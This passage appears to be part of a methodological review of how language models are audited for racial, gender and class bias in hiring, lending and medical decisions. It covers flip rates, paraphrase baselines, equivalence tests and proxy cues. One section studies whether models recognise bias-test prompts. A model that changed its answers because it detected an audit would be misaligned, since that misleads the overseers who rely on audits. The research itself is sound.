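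The result is weaker evidence that race was the reason. The names come from the same lists as before, so they may also convey class, and Wilson and Caliskan's result suggests that a model may respond to how common a name is. The result for one prompt also doesn't establish what would happen with other prompts an employer might write. Karvonen and Marks tested fewer résumés, but they changed the context while keeping the model and the résumés the same, so they can have some confidence that the context produced the gap. Their experiment is more useful to a company deciding whether to rely on a clean audit.

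### How an average of zero can mislead

Suppose an auditor gives a model 1,000 pairs of applications for engineering jobs and 1,000 for nursing jobs, with a man and a woman in each pair. In engineering, the model accepts only the man in 60 pairs and only the woman in 10. In nursing, the numbers are reversed. Across all 2,000 pairs, 70 decisions favour the man and 70 favour the woman, so the overall gap is zero and McNemar's test detects no difference. But the model favours men by 5 percentage points in engineering and women by 5 points in nursing, and the preference for women in nursing doesn't help a woman applying for engineering jobs.

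Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes a similar result. Researchers had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations and then had models screen them. The average gap between men and women was near zero, but women did worse in some occupations where most workers are men and better in some where most are women. Kline and colleagues had found that differences between companies cancelled out in a similar way.

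The wording of the job advertisement can also reverse the direction of the bias. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), openly available models favoured non-white candidates when the advertisement used inclusive language, and penalised them when it used coded language about cultural fit. The study gave these candidates a racial label instead of a name. An auditor who mixed both kinds of advertisement could find an average effect of race close to zero, even if the model was sensitive to race in nearly every case.

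Combining groups can also hide effects. Jiafu An and co-authors had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and Keita and colleagues report that the model scored women higher and Black men lower. An average for all Black applicants would mix the penalty for the men with the advantage for the women.

GPT-5.4-mini's clean result probably doesn't conceal similar large preferences that differ from job to job and cancel out. The model changed its answer in 1,775 of the 24,024 racial pairs, a higher flip rate than GPT-3.5-turbo's, with 871 flips in favour of white names and 904 in favour of Black ones. These flips could be random or could reflect such preferences. Gao and colleagues calculated the reported interval by resampling whole advertisements. If the model had strongly favoured white applicants for some advertisements and Black applicants for others, the four pairs for each advertisement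 would have tended to flip the same way, and the interval would have been wider than for unrelated pairs. It is almost exactly as wide as for unrelated pairs, though preferences of a few points in each direction would barely affect the width.

All of those advertisements were for entry-level work, with titles such as analyst, coordinator and assistant, so the experiment could not have detected bias that appears only in applications for senior management or nursing jobs. An auditor can sample many occupations and report the gap for each, but that takes far more pairs, since each occupation needs enough discordant pairs for McNemar's test to detect an imbalance. Testing many occupations also produces some false positives, so the auditor has to require stronger evidence for each gap.

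The same masking occurs in real hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, studied 4 million applications that one vendor's software had assessed for 156 employers. Earlier research had pooled a vendor's data and found little adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found that about 26% of Black applicants' applications were for positions where the software's selections had an adverse impact on Black applicants.

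## Control experiments on the audits themselves

GPT-5.4-mini, which showed no detectable racial gap in Gao and colleagues' experiment, still changed its answer in 7.4% of the racial pairs. Those changes may have had little to do with the race the names suggested, since some other small edit might have changed the same answers. Several teams have run controls to find out how much of an audit's result comes from the protected attribute and how much comes from the way the auditor asked the question.

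### The noise floor

The noise floor is how often a model changes its answer when the auditor runs the same prompt again. A flip rate no higher than the noise floor is no evidence that the edit affected the model's answers.

Richard Young and Alice Matthews measured the noise floor in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They gave four small models six emergency cases, varied the patient's stated race and sex, and asked the models to rate the pain and recommend a painkiller. One model, Ministral 3, changed whether it recommended a strong opioid in 7.6% of comparisons between a white man and another patient. When they re-ran identical prompts, it changed its recommendation in 17.1% of comparisons.

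Changing the patient appeared to make the model steadier because of the seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. The comparisons between patients used the same seed on both sides, while the re-runs used different ones. When the comparisons between patients also used different seeds, changing the patient switched the decision in 18.8% of them, slightly above the noise floor. An auditor therefore has to measure the flip rate and the noise floor in the same way before comparing them.

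Young and Matthews then tested 17 models, some under several settings. Changing the patient's identity typically altered answers only about half a percentage point more often than repeating the same question did.

At a temperature of zero, however, re-running a prompt seldom changes the answer, so almost any edit that flips a few answers will exceed the noise floor. To learn whether the attribute caused the changes, the auditor has to compare the edit with one that leaves the attribute unchanged.

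### Swapping gender and rewording a sentence

Yang and colleagues argue that every edit to a prompt is a compound treatment. This would not matter if every way of setting a variable to a given value had the same effect, a condition epidemiologists call treatment variation irrelevance. If this condition fails, "the effect of gender" has no single value.

Yang and colleagues use a paraphrase baseline instead of trying to remove the problem. They measure how much a model's answers change after an edit that keeps the meaning, and check whether the gender swap changes them more.

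Their main example uses 919 medical exam questions, each describing a patient and offering four answers. They first discarded questions where gender was clinically relevant, then made two versions of each remaining question. In one, they swapped the patient's gender. In the other, GPT-5.2 reworded a single sentence, changing about the same share of the text as the swap. For example, "somewhat intense" might become "fairly intense".

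The edits need to match in size because bigger edits flip more answers. In a separate test, the researchers asked models whether patients could look after themselves at home. Rewording 5% of the text flipped 6% of one model's answers, and rewording 60% flipped 14%.

On the exam questions, swapping gender flipped 14.9% of a small DeepSeek model's answers and paraphrasing flipped 14.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. A larger DeepSeek model changed its answers less often, but the gender swap flipped 7.4% of them and the paraphrase 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. The small model's figures, the best known from this paper, therefore don't describe language models in general.

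### How the comparison works

Flip rates miss any change too small to alter the final answer. Yang and colleagues therefore also compare the probabilities that the model gives to each possible answer, using a measure of distance called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

The result is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, the answer stays the same, but the distance is about 0.02. For each question i, the researchers subtract one distance from another:

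Δᵢ = JSD(original, swapped) − JSD(original, paraphrased)

They then test whether the average Δ is greater than zero. A flip rate has only one value for the whole set of questions, so they redraw the questions at random many times and count how often the swap's flip rate is no longer higher than the paraphrase's.

A test like this could be too strict to find anything. A control experiment checked for this by swapping the patient's gender and asking the model, "Is this patient male?" Two Llama 3.1 models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far above the baseline. Adding one year to the patient's age, which should not affect the answer, had almost no effect.

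The next control experiment revisited a published study that had reported that models' medical advice was sensitive to gender and writing style. That study used 100 patient descriptions and four kinds of edit: swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain language, and adding colourful language. In the control experiment, only 5 of 120 tests exceeded the paraphrase baseline, all of them for colourful language on the smaller model.

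The same data show how much weaker the noise floor is as a control. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 exceeded the noise floor, but only 2 of those also exceeded the paraphrase baseline. Two of the 12 that dropped out were gender swaps on the larger model. (The two tests use different statistics, which may account for part of the drop.)

The Llama models also answered DiscrimEval, the questions on which Claude 2 had favoured women and most non-white groups. None of the 14 comparisons with a white man of 60 exceeded the paraphrase baseline on either model, even though the pattern initially looked similar to Claude 2's. On the larger model, for example, describing the person as Black raised the log odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00. This doesn't overturn the finding about Claude 2, which is a different model.

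### When a small tilt adds up

The distance between two sets of probabilities ignores the direction of a change, so a fall from 95% to 85% counts as much as a rise from 85% to 95%. Flip rates ignore direction too, and this limits what a paraphrase baseline can rule out.

Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 loan applications from men and makes two copies of each, one reworded and one with the name changed to a woman's. The results below are invented.

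| Edit | Approvals lost | Approvals gained | Flip rate | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 70 | 70 | 14% | none |
| Woman's name | 100 | 40 | 14% | 60 fewer approvals |

Changing the name to a woman's flips decisions no more often than paraphrasing does. But women would get 60 fewer loans per thousand applications, and McNemar's test gives a statistic of about 25, far larger than chance would produce. Even a small tilt in one direction affects the total over many applications, because it doesn't cancel out as random flips mostly do.

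GPT-3.5-turbo's flip rate was modest, and a paraphrase might well have matched it, but about two thirds of the flips favoured white names.

Paraphrases can also push answers in one direction, so an auditor can't assume that their effects cancel out. Yang and colleagues repeated an old study in which GPT-2 decided whether to give patients pain relief. They compared eight groups of patients in 28 pairings, and in every pairing, rewording the case alone shifted the average probability of refusal by a statistically significant amount before correction for multiple testing. Swapping one group for the other did so in only 13 pairings. The sensible control is therefore to compare the average direction of the swap's effect with that of several paraphrases.

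They did test direction in another experiment, on 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses. Two Qwen3 models had to say which profession each person had. The researchers swapped the gender of every biography and fitted

change in log odds of "professor" = β × direction + error

where direction is +1 for a swap to a woman and −1 for a swap to a man. They found a β of about −0.5 for both models, and the effect was far too consistent to be chance. For a biography that the model found evenly balanced, becoming a woman's would cut the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. Most biographies were nowhere near evenly balanced, so few answers changed. On the larger model, the flip rate exceeded the paraphrase baseline by only 0.7 percentage points, and an auditor who reported just that figure might have called the model unbiased.

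The DiscrimEval result has no such test of direction. All four non-white groups had positive average effects on the larger Llama model, from 0.69 to 1.00 in log odds. A consistent preference for non-white people would fit these figures, although the four effects share a reference person, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate results would be. Each comparison also used only 70 questions, and if some paraphrases slightly changed the meaning, the baseline was too high. Yang and colleagues therefore describe their null results as effects they could not distinguish from paraphrasing, which is a much weaker claim than equal treatment.

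A high baseline also does little to weaken the complaint of the person refused. If a lender's model turns down a woman but would have approved her under a man's name, her name was a but-for cause of the refusal, even if rewording a sentence would also have reversed it. It is harder to say whether her sex was the cause, because a name conveys more than sex.

### Rating, deciding and ranking

The format of the question could matter as much as its wording. Martin Lukk reported in 2026 that language models favoured minority applicants for charitable aid when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. If that were generally true, an auditor could get either result by choosing the format.

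Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each field, they tested 12 applications or cases, each under 40 different names. The models rated each one from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked candidates in sets of four, with ties allowed.

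Some of the ranked sets contained one application under four names, which makes it obvious that they are audits. In others, the four applications differed in quality, and the researchers rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at every quality level and list position. No single one of these varied sets looks like an audit, but any racial preference should still show up across many of them.

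The 36 planned comparisons were of Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white applicants, and of women with men, in three formats and three fields. None showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than white applicants, a difference within the margin of error. The reversal between rating and ranking did not appear in any field.

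The ratings may slightly favor Black applicants, who scored 0.047 points higher than white applicants in hiring and 0.045 higher in lending, about half the 0.090 points that Lukk found. Each interval excludes zero on its own, but with 36 comparisons, about two would do so by chance. The evidence is therefore weak, though the difference is in the same direction as in most of the hiring experiments with name swaps.

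List position affected rankings about as much as any demographic attribute did. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049. The interval for the difference includes zero, so position may not have mattered more. Still, an auditor who always listed the white applicant first could have found a racial gap even if race had no effect.

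Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a false gap. When they repeated part of the hiring test with a reworded instruction, Black applicants scored 0.32 points lower than white applicants. They had accidentally assigned the Black names in that part to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original instruction, against 3.39 for those with white names. Accounting for this difference reduced the gap to 0.01. The researchers had created a correlated feature themselves, and they found it only because they had the original ratings.

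### Planted disparities and equivalence bounds

An experiment that finds no gap may be too small to detect one. To test for this with a planted disparity, the researcher takes the model's real answers, adds a penalty of known size against one group, and checks whether the analysis recovers it.

Vohra and Ravikiran planted four penalties in their triage rankings.

| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
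|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected the two larger planted penalties but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The largest ranking penalty in Lukk's study, against Asian applicants, was only 0.067 places. The test therefore shows that the method can detect a large enough penalty, but not that it would have detected one of the size in dispute.

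An equivalence test checks whether a gap is small enough to disregard. The researcher decides beforehand how large a gap would matter, sets a margin of that size on either side of zero, and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the real gap. If the whole interval falls inside the margin, the researcher can reject a gap that large. If part of it falls outside, the question stays open, even if the estimate is close to zero.

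For rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran set the margin at Lukk's 0.067 places. Their first 150 sets of hiring candidates put the difference between Black and white applicants at 0.03 places, but the 95% interval ran from −0.15 to 0.20, too wide to rule out a penalty of 0.067. They then ran another 600 sets. The estimate fell to 0.008 places, and the 90% interval extended no further than 0.052 from zero, inside the margin. They disclose that they added these sets after seeing the first result, and they excluded them from the 36 planned comparisons.

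The researchers ran extra rankings only for hiring, so only there could they exclude a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's. The smallest penalty the experiment could reliably detect was 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 in triage, about 2 and 3.5 times the margin, so it could have missed a penalty of Lukk's size in both fields. The ratings were more precise and allowed the researchers to exclude a gap of the published size in all three fields.

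Even in hiring, the result applies to rankings that allow ties. Lukk's reversal might depend partly on forcing a model to put equal candidates in order, as *Beyond the Name* did with its forced choices.

Choosing the margin also involves judgement. In Young and Matthews' study, every difference in pain ratings between patients was equivalent to zero within one point on a ten-point scale. They consider that margin generous, but on one set of 50 cases nearly all the differences also fell within a quarter of a point. Their first experiment could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in the decision to prescribe a strong opioid, which matters more to a patient than the pain rating.

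### Models that recognise the test

When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models the same application under four names associated with different races, the models ranked all four equally every time. An auditor could take this as proof of fairness, or suspect that the models had detected a bias test and adjusted their rankings in response.

Another control counts against both readings. The researchers made sets in which the four candidates had names of the same race and sex, and differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models ranked the candidates equally in all of these sets too, but never did so when the applications differed in quality. The ties therefore aren't evidence that the models treat race specially. The instructions allowed equal ranks, which are an obvious response to four applications of the same quality.

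To find out whether the models recognised the test, the researchers showed each model its own earlier request in a new session and asked what the request was for. When choosing from a list of possible purposes, the models called every obvious set a test of fairness or bias. When answering in their own words, they did so 89% of the time, and the rate was the same when only a hobby differed. Recognition and identical applications always occurred together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

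The list of purposes was a poor measure because the multiple-choice format largely prompted the models' answers. When choosing from the list, the models called 70% of the disguised sets fairness tests, but they also chose that label for 74% of similar sets with no difference in race or sex. When answering in their own words, they described only 2% of the disguised sets as fairness tests.

The results are more reassuring for audits that submit one application at a time, as most of the name-swap experiments do. None of the models' open-ended answers about the purpose of those requests identified them as a bias test. This gives only a lower bound on how often models recognize the test, because a model may detect that a prompt looks like a test without mentioning it when asked.

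### Spelling out "White"

Some audits state a person's race instead of using a name, which creates a different problem. American writers often mention race when a president or chief executive is Black, but seldom when the person is white. Linguists call the labeled version "marked". A prompt about a "White president" therefore sounds odd, while one about a "Black president" does not, so the two prompts differ in more than race.

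Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, found that a wide range of models too often classified text about white people as negative when it stated their race. An earlier version of the paper, *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (2024), explains the method. The researchers put different racial adjectives into sentences such as "A cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics", asked models whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative, and counted the mistakes. The models often did similarly badly on sentences about white and African American people, which is hard to explain by prejudice alone.

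They suggest that the mistakes happen because the word "White" is unusual. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by training a model on text that labels white people as often as anyone else. In the 2024 version, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B showed the smallest differences between groups in how often they wrongly gave a negative answer, so the problem may be shrinking.

If the explanation is right, audits that state race will tend to make models look more favourable to Black people than they are. This distortion cannot explain GPT-4 Turbo's lower approval rate for mortgage borrowers labelled Black, because it would raise that rate. It could explain part of the preference for non-white people on DiscrimEval.

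A third version of the prompt, with no cue, helps to locate such effects. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) compared named résumés with copies that said "Name Redacted". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored an underqualified candidate 8 to 24 points lower out of 100 with a name than without one, across all six combinations of race and sex. Comparing the named groups only with each other would have missed the part of this penalty that they all shared. The version without a name is not a neutral standard either, because real applicants don't redact their names.

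### Passing by indifference

Hiring software that gives every résumé a score of 90 would pass these audits because it treats every pair alike, even though its scores don't distinguish good applicants from bad ones. Its flip rate would be zero, so it would not exceed any paraphrase baseline. It would also show no gap on McNemar's test and meet any equivalence bound.

Young and Matthews came across a mild case by accident. In a pilot, their descriptions included the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10. Two of the four models returned that number every time, whoever the patient was. Their answers did not differ by race because they were copying the rating, and the researchers removed it before the main experiment.

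Webster deliberately tested for the problem in 13 versions of eight companies' free chatbots. He first submitted three résumés under 18 names. For two of the résumés, the fast version of Grok gave every group the same average score as the copy without a name, which would make it one of the fairest models in the test. He then submitted each résumé for the wrong jobs as well as the right one. For a human resources manager job, the scores out of 100 were as follows.

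| Résumé | Fast Grok | Fast ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources manager | 92 | 83 |
| Call-centre manager in banking | 92 | 61 |
| Finance manager | 89 | 24 |

Whether a résumé matched the job explained none of the variation in Grok's scores and 79% of the variation in ChatGPT's. Grok's scores did vary, however, when each candidate applied for the intended job. The experiment used only three résumés, too few to rank the chatbots, and the chatbots all date from mid-2025. It is still a clear example of how a model's scores can look neutral about names without reflecting what they are supposed to measure.

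Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built a larger test in which the right answer is known. They started from real job descriptions and had language models write a résumé that met exactly the stated requirements. They then made a worse version by removing one to three required qualifications, and a better version by adding up to three preferred ones. A competent screener should choose the better of two unequal candidates. They also made equal pairs, in which the two résumés described the same qualifications in different words and suggested different races or sexes, and a competent screener should decline to choose between them.

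As a check, they repeated the test on anonymised résumés that real people had posted on Reddit, for jobs in software engineering.

| Model | Chose the better candidate | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 50% |

On the equal pairs alone, Llama 3.3 70B looks better than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. But it also declined to choose in 57% of the unequal pairs, where one candidate was plainly better qualified, so its abstentions between equally qualified Black and white candidates are poor evidence of fairness. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same as Llama on equal pairs, but its score is much stronger evidence because it usually distinguished between candidates whose qualifications differed.

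Declining to choose can also hide a preference. When Castleman and colleagues made the models pick one candidate from each equal pair, in random order, the models tended to select white men least often. GPT-5 showed hardly any difference between groups, but Claude Sonnet 4 selected the groups at unequal rates even though it was the most accurate model on the unequal pairs.

These figures probably overstate how well the models distinguish stronger applicants from weaker ones. One candidate in each unequal pair had all the other's qualifications and more, whereas real applicants usually have different strengths. Language models also edited the résumés, which may have made the differences easy for other models to spot. An auditor can easily add the same check to any name-swap experiment by including some pairs in which one applicant lacks a qualification that the job requires. If the model treats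 those two applicants alike as well, its equal treatment of Emily and Lakisha is no evidence that it would judge them fairly.

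## Experiments that vary the correlated features

A minimal pair changes one cue and holds fixed the features that usually go with it. Some researchers now vary those features. They signal the same group in several ways, remove the names but leave the hobbies, mix men's names with women's descriptions, or build populations of résumés in which schooling and experience differ between groups roughly as they do in real life.

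### Four cues for one group

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor about two days of unexplained weight loss. To signal that the user is a Black man, an auditor could add a note stating this or giving the user's name as Tyrone. The auditor could also translate the question into African American English ("I done had unexplained weight loss") or insert an earlier conversation with a Black man before it. Most auditors pick one of these cues and report the result as the effect of race.

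*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared all four. The researchers expanded 501 questions about health, pay and the law into 14,440 and combined these with the cues to make 14.8 million prompts, which they gave to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. They chose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on the user's race or sex.

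For each question, the researchers measured how far a cue moved the model's answer from its answer with no cue. They then correlated two sets of these shifts across questions. A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall together perfectly from question to question, even if one is higher throughout.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same group, two different lists of names | 0.99 |
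| Same group, two collections of earlier conversations | 0.92 |
| Same group, a name and a stated identity | 0.84 |
| Same group, dialect and any other cue | 0.49 |
| Same group, different kinds of cue (all pairs) | 0.66 |
| Black and white users, same kind of cue | 0.98 |

The kind of cue therefore affected the pattern of answers much more than the group did. The close agreement between lists of names offers little reassurance, because Black names and white names also agreed at about 0.99. Much of the agreement probably comes from the note about the user's name, which all these prompts contained.

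However, a correlation of 0.98 doesn't show that the models treated the two groups equally. Suppose white names change the recommended salary on three questions by +$2,000, $0 and −$1,000, and Black names change it by +$1,000, −$1,000 and −$2,000. The correlation is exactly 1, but on every question the model advises users with Black names to ask for $1,000 less than users with white names.

Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared average outcomes for Black and white users. The averages were usually close when the cues were names or earlier conversations, but often differed when the cue was dialect or a stated identity. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues favoured Black users and others favoured white users. An auditor who used only names could have found little or no gap in a model that answers speakers of African American English differently.

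Some of that difference may have nothing to do with race. Translating a question into dialect rewords it, whereas adding a name does not, and a model may react to any rewording. A fair test would compare the dialect version with a paraphrase that changes the question by a similar amount, as Yang and colleagues did for gender swaps.

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tried six cues on seven models and collected about 10.5 million responses. When they compared groups, they also found that the choice of cue could change the conclusion about bias, and that direct statements of identity produced larger gaps than subtler cues. Users rarely tell a chatbot their race, so audits that state it may exaggerate the gaps in ordinary use. Responses to the different cues were highly correlated overall, but this doesn't show that the cues had similar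 effects, because the correlation was between the answers themselves, not the shifts from a version without a cue. If a question about chest pain gets a yes under every cue and a question about a mild cough gets a no, the correlation will be high even if the cues have different effects.

### Dialect and what people write about

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) had already used dialect to find a gap that direct questions missed. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, they adapted an old method from linguistics in which people hear the same speaker in two dialects and judge the speaker's character. They gave twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard English, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy", and asked about the person who wrote them.

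The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. When given only a tweet-length statement from a defendant accused of an unspecified crime, they convicted 68.7% of the time if the statement was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. For a defendant guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Yet when Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the adjectives the models linked most strongly with them were all positive. Training with human feedback had improved the models' explicit descriptions of African Americans but had no clear effect on their responses to the dialect.

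Those models are now old, and courts don't decide cases from a single tweet, so the contrast between the two cues matters more than the percentages. Hofmann and colleagues also tested text in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and text with random errors. Neither produced the same stereotypes to the same degree, so a general bias against non-standard English cannot account for the results.

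The experiment had two versions. The first paired each tweet in African American English with a translation that had the same meaning, which isolated grammar and vocabulary. The second used unrelated tweets, so the writers could also differ in what they talked about. This is closer to what happens when an employer's software reads applicants' social media posts. Both versions gave broadly similar results, so differences in topic are unlikely to have produced the gap.

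### Class signals in names

Names also convey several features at once, as Gaddis found when he tested which names people connect with race. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, checked whether language models make the same connections. Their test gives each fictitious job applicant, borrower or patient six names, one for each combination of three racial groups and two sexes. The models identified the intended race almost perfectly, and their guesses about social status varied with it. Morla and colleagues therefore attribute any gap in their results to everything a name conveys rather than to race alone.

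Comparing six names instead of two can also make noise look like bias, and an earlier draft of the paper made this mistake. It divided the range of six scores by the difference between two runs of the same prompt, and treated a ratio of about 2.4 as a sign of substantial bias. But the range of six random draws is larger on average than the difference between two, even when there is no bias. If the noise is normally distributed, the expected range is 2.53 standard deviations for six draws and 1.13 for two, a ratio of about 2.25. Nearly all of the apparent bias therefore came from comparing a range of six scores with a range of two. After the correction, the paper found small effects in four of its hiring tests, with white men's names scoring lowest in all four.

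A model that can infer class from a name may still ignore class when making a decision. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with Chilean surnames, some of which are strongly associated with the elite. When eight models had to divide 100 points between levels of social status, they gave high status 6 to 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones. The models then scored matched applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. In five of the eight, the effect of an elite surname was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the other three showed no consistent preference. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, at 62 points, but elite surnames hardly changed its decisions.

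This weakens, but doesn't remove, the objection that the class conveyed by a name could cause the effects seen in name-swap experiments. These applications contained plenty of relevant evidence, and a model with less evidence might rely on the surname. Results for Chilean surnames also don't show how a model treats a name like Lakisha. The finding does mean that an auditor can't conclude a model's decision is biased just because the model recognises a stereotype.

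### Résumés without names

Many employers remove names before anyone reads an application. To study the clues to ethnicity and gender that remain, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote a nameless résumé for each of 100 real jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of it. All 40 had the same qualifications, but each had an extra section listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or white man or woman. One version might list Mandarin and building computers, while another might list Tamil and classical Indian dance.

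Eighteen models then guessed each applicant's ethnicity and sex. Their F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for sex. People did about as well, which shows how stereotyped the details were.

Tan and colleagues removed details from the résumés one category at a time to learn which ones revealed the applicant's ethnicity and sex. With only languages left, Gemini 3 Flash could still identify ethnicity, but its score for sex was 0.474, about the same as guessing. Adding activities raised that score to 0.774, then volunteering raised it to 0.861 and hobbies to 0.980, so details that were each a weak proxy for sex identified it almost perfectly when combined.

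However, they always removed languages last, so the experiment never tested whether a résumé without languages would still reveal ethnicity. *Beyond the Name* tests this with 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney, which all list English as the only language and differ only in a few sentences about community work, activities and interests. Nine models classified the applicants' backgrounds as Anglo, Chinese, Indian, Vietnamese, First Nations or unclear. They identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but with the faintest cues their accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% depending on the model, so an audit with only explicit cues would not have revealed these differences.

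An employer can delete a language field with a simple rule, but it is harder to delete sentences about someone's volunteering without also deleting evidence of what the person has done.

Software itself can add such traces. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had models write German résumés from 30 anonymous profiles, each under 40 different names. They deleted the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones. A simple classifier based only on which words appeared could still reliably tell men's résumés from women's, because the models used different neutral words for the two. The difference between Turkish and German names left much fainter traces. An applicant who gets help from a chatbot may submit a résumé that reveals her sex through wording she didn't choose, much as the letters in Bohren and colleagues' experiment put women at a disadvantage.

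### From recognition to decisions

Tan and colleagues also asked their models to judge the résumés, and found a consistent order among the groups. When the models compared each version with the same résumé lacking the extra section, Chinese men did best, with an average rank of 1.32 among the eight groups, and Indian applicants did worst. When the models scored each résumé separately, Chinese men again did best and Malay women did worst. The gap between the best and worst groups averaged a modest 6 to 7 percentage points in both tests.

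The scoring test measured how often a group's résumés reached the highest score given for the job. This makes small differences look large. If a model gives one version 86 and another 85, the first counts as a success and the second as a failure, the same result as if the second had scored 40. The measure is reasonable for employers who interview only the top scorers, because they would magnify the difference in the same way, but it is less informative about employers who interview everyone above 70.

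*Beyond the Name* found almost no difference between groups when models scored its résumés. Any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points out of 100, and most models shortlisted everybody. The ranking of the groups by top scores varied between models, with wide margins of error. The conflict with the Singapore results may come from the cues, since the Singapore résumés included languages and strongly gendered hobbies, or from the models, since the Singapore study included commercial ones. The Singapore study also had five times as many base résumés, which makes a small but steady preference easier to detect.

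An auditor could have made this near-zero result look like serious discrimination by reporting the ratio from the forced choices, which was 0.39, far below four fifths. With ties allowed, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of the pairs equal. When the models had to choose, they tended to choose a résumé with an extra section over one without, even when the section suggested no particular group. They chose this neutral version more often than any of the ethnic versions.

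That last result is also relevant to the Singapore comparisons, because they compare a résumé with an extra section to one without. A model may rate the longer résumé higher for being more complete, or lower for padding. But this effect cannot explain why Chinese applicants did better than Indian ones, since both had the extra section.

A harder question is whether the cues were irrelevant to the jobs. Tan and colleagues concede that a robotics club may suggest technical interest, but they point out that the order of the groups was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations. When languages were the only difference, the Chinese version won most often in all four models they tested. They had also excluded every job that asked for a particular language. But about three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, and an employer there might reasonably value Mandarin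 in a job that involves customers, even if the advertisement doesn't mention it. The same word can be both a qualification and a proxy for ethnicity, and an auditor can't determine how to count it from experiments on the model alone.

### Taking a bundle apart

When two versions of a résumé differ in several ways, an auditor can find out which difference mattered by creating new versions that combine features of both. Keita and colleagues did this with 300 résumés, combining men's and women's names, titles and pronouns with both men's and women's descriptions.

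| | "Empathetic" description | "Decisive" description |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's name, title and pronouns | $60,000 | $60,900 |
| Man's name, title and pronouns | $60,600 | $61,500 |

The full gap between a woman with the typical woman's description and a man with the typical man's description is $1,500. The name, title and pronouns account for $600 of it, or 40%, which is the difference between the two rows in either column. The description accounts for the other $900, the difference between the two columns in either row. The two parts add up because the effect of the name is the same in both columns. If the bottom-right figure were $62,100, a man's name would add $600 with one description and $1,200 with the other, and the auditor could not give a single figure for its share.

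In the real experiment, the name, title and pronouns explained at most about three fifths of the salary gap, so an auditor who changed only those would have missed the rest. Whether the rest is discrimination depends on where the descriptions come from. Keita and colleagues had a language model generate most of them to fit stereotypes found in letters of recommendation and job advertisements. With real applicants, the gap reproduces the referees' bias if they call a woman empathetic and a man decisive for the same conduct, but it may not if the two applicants really work differently.

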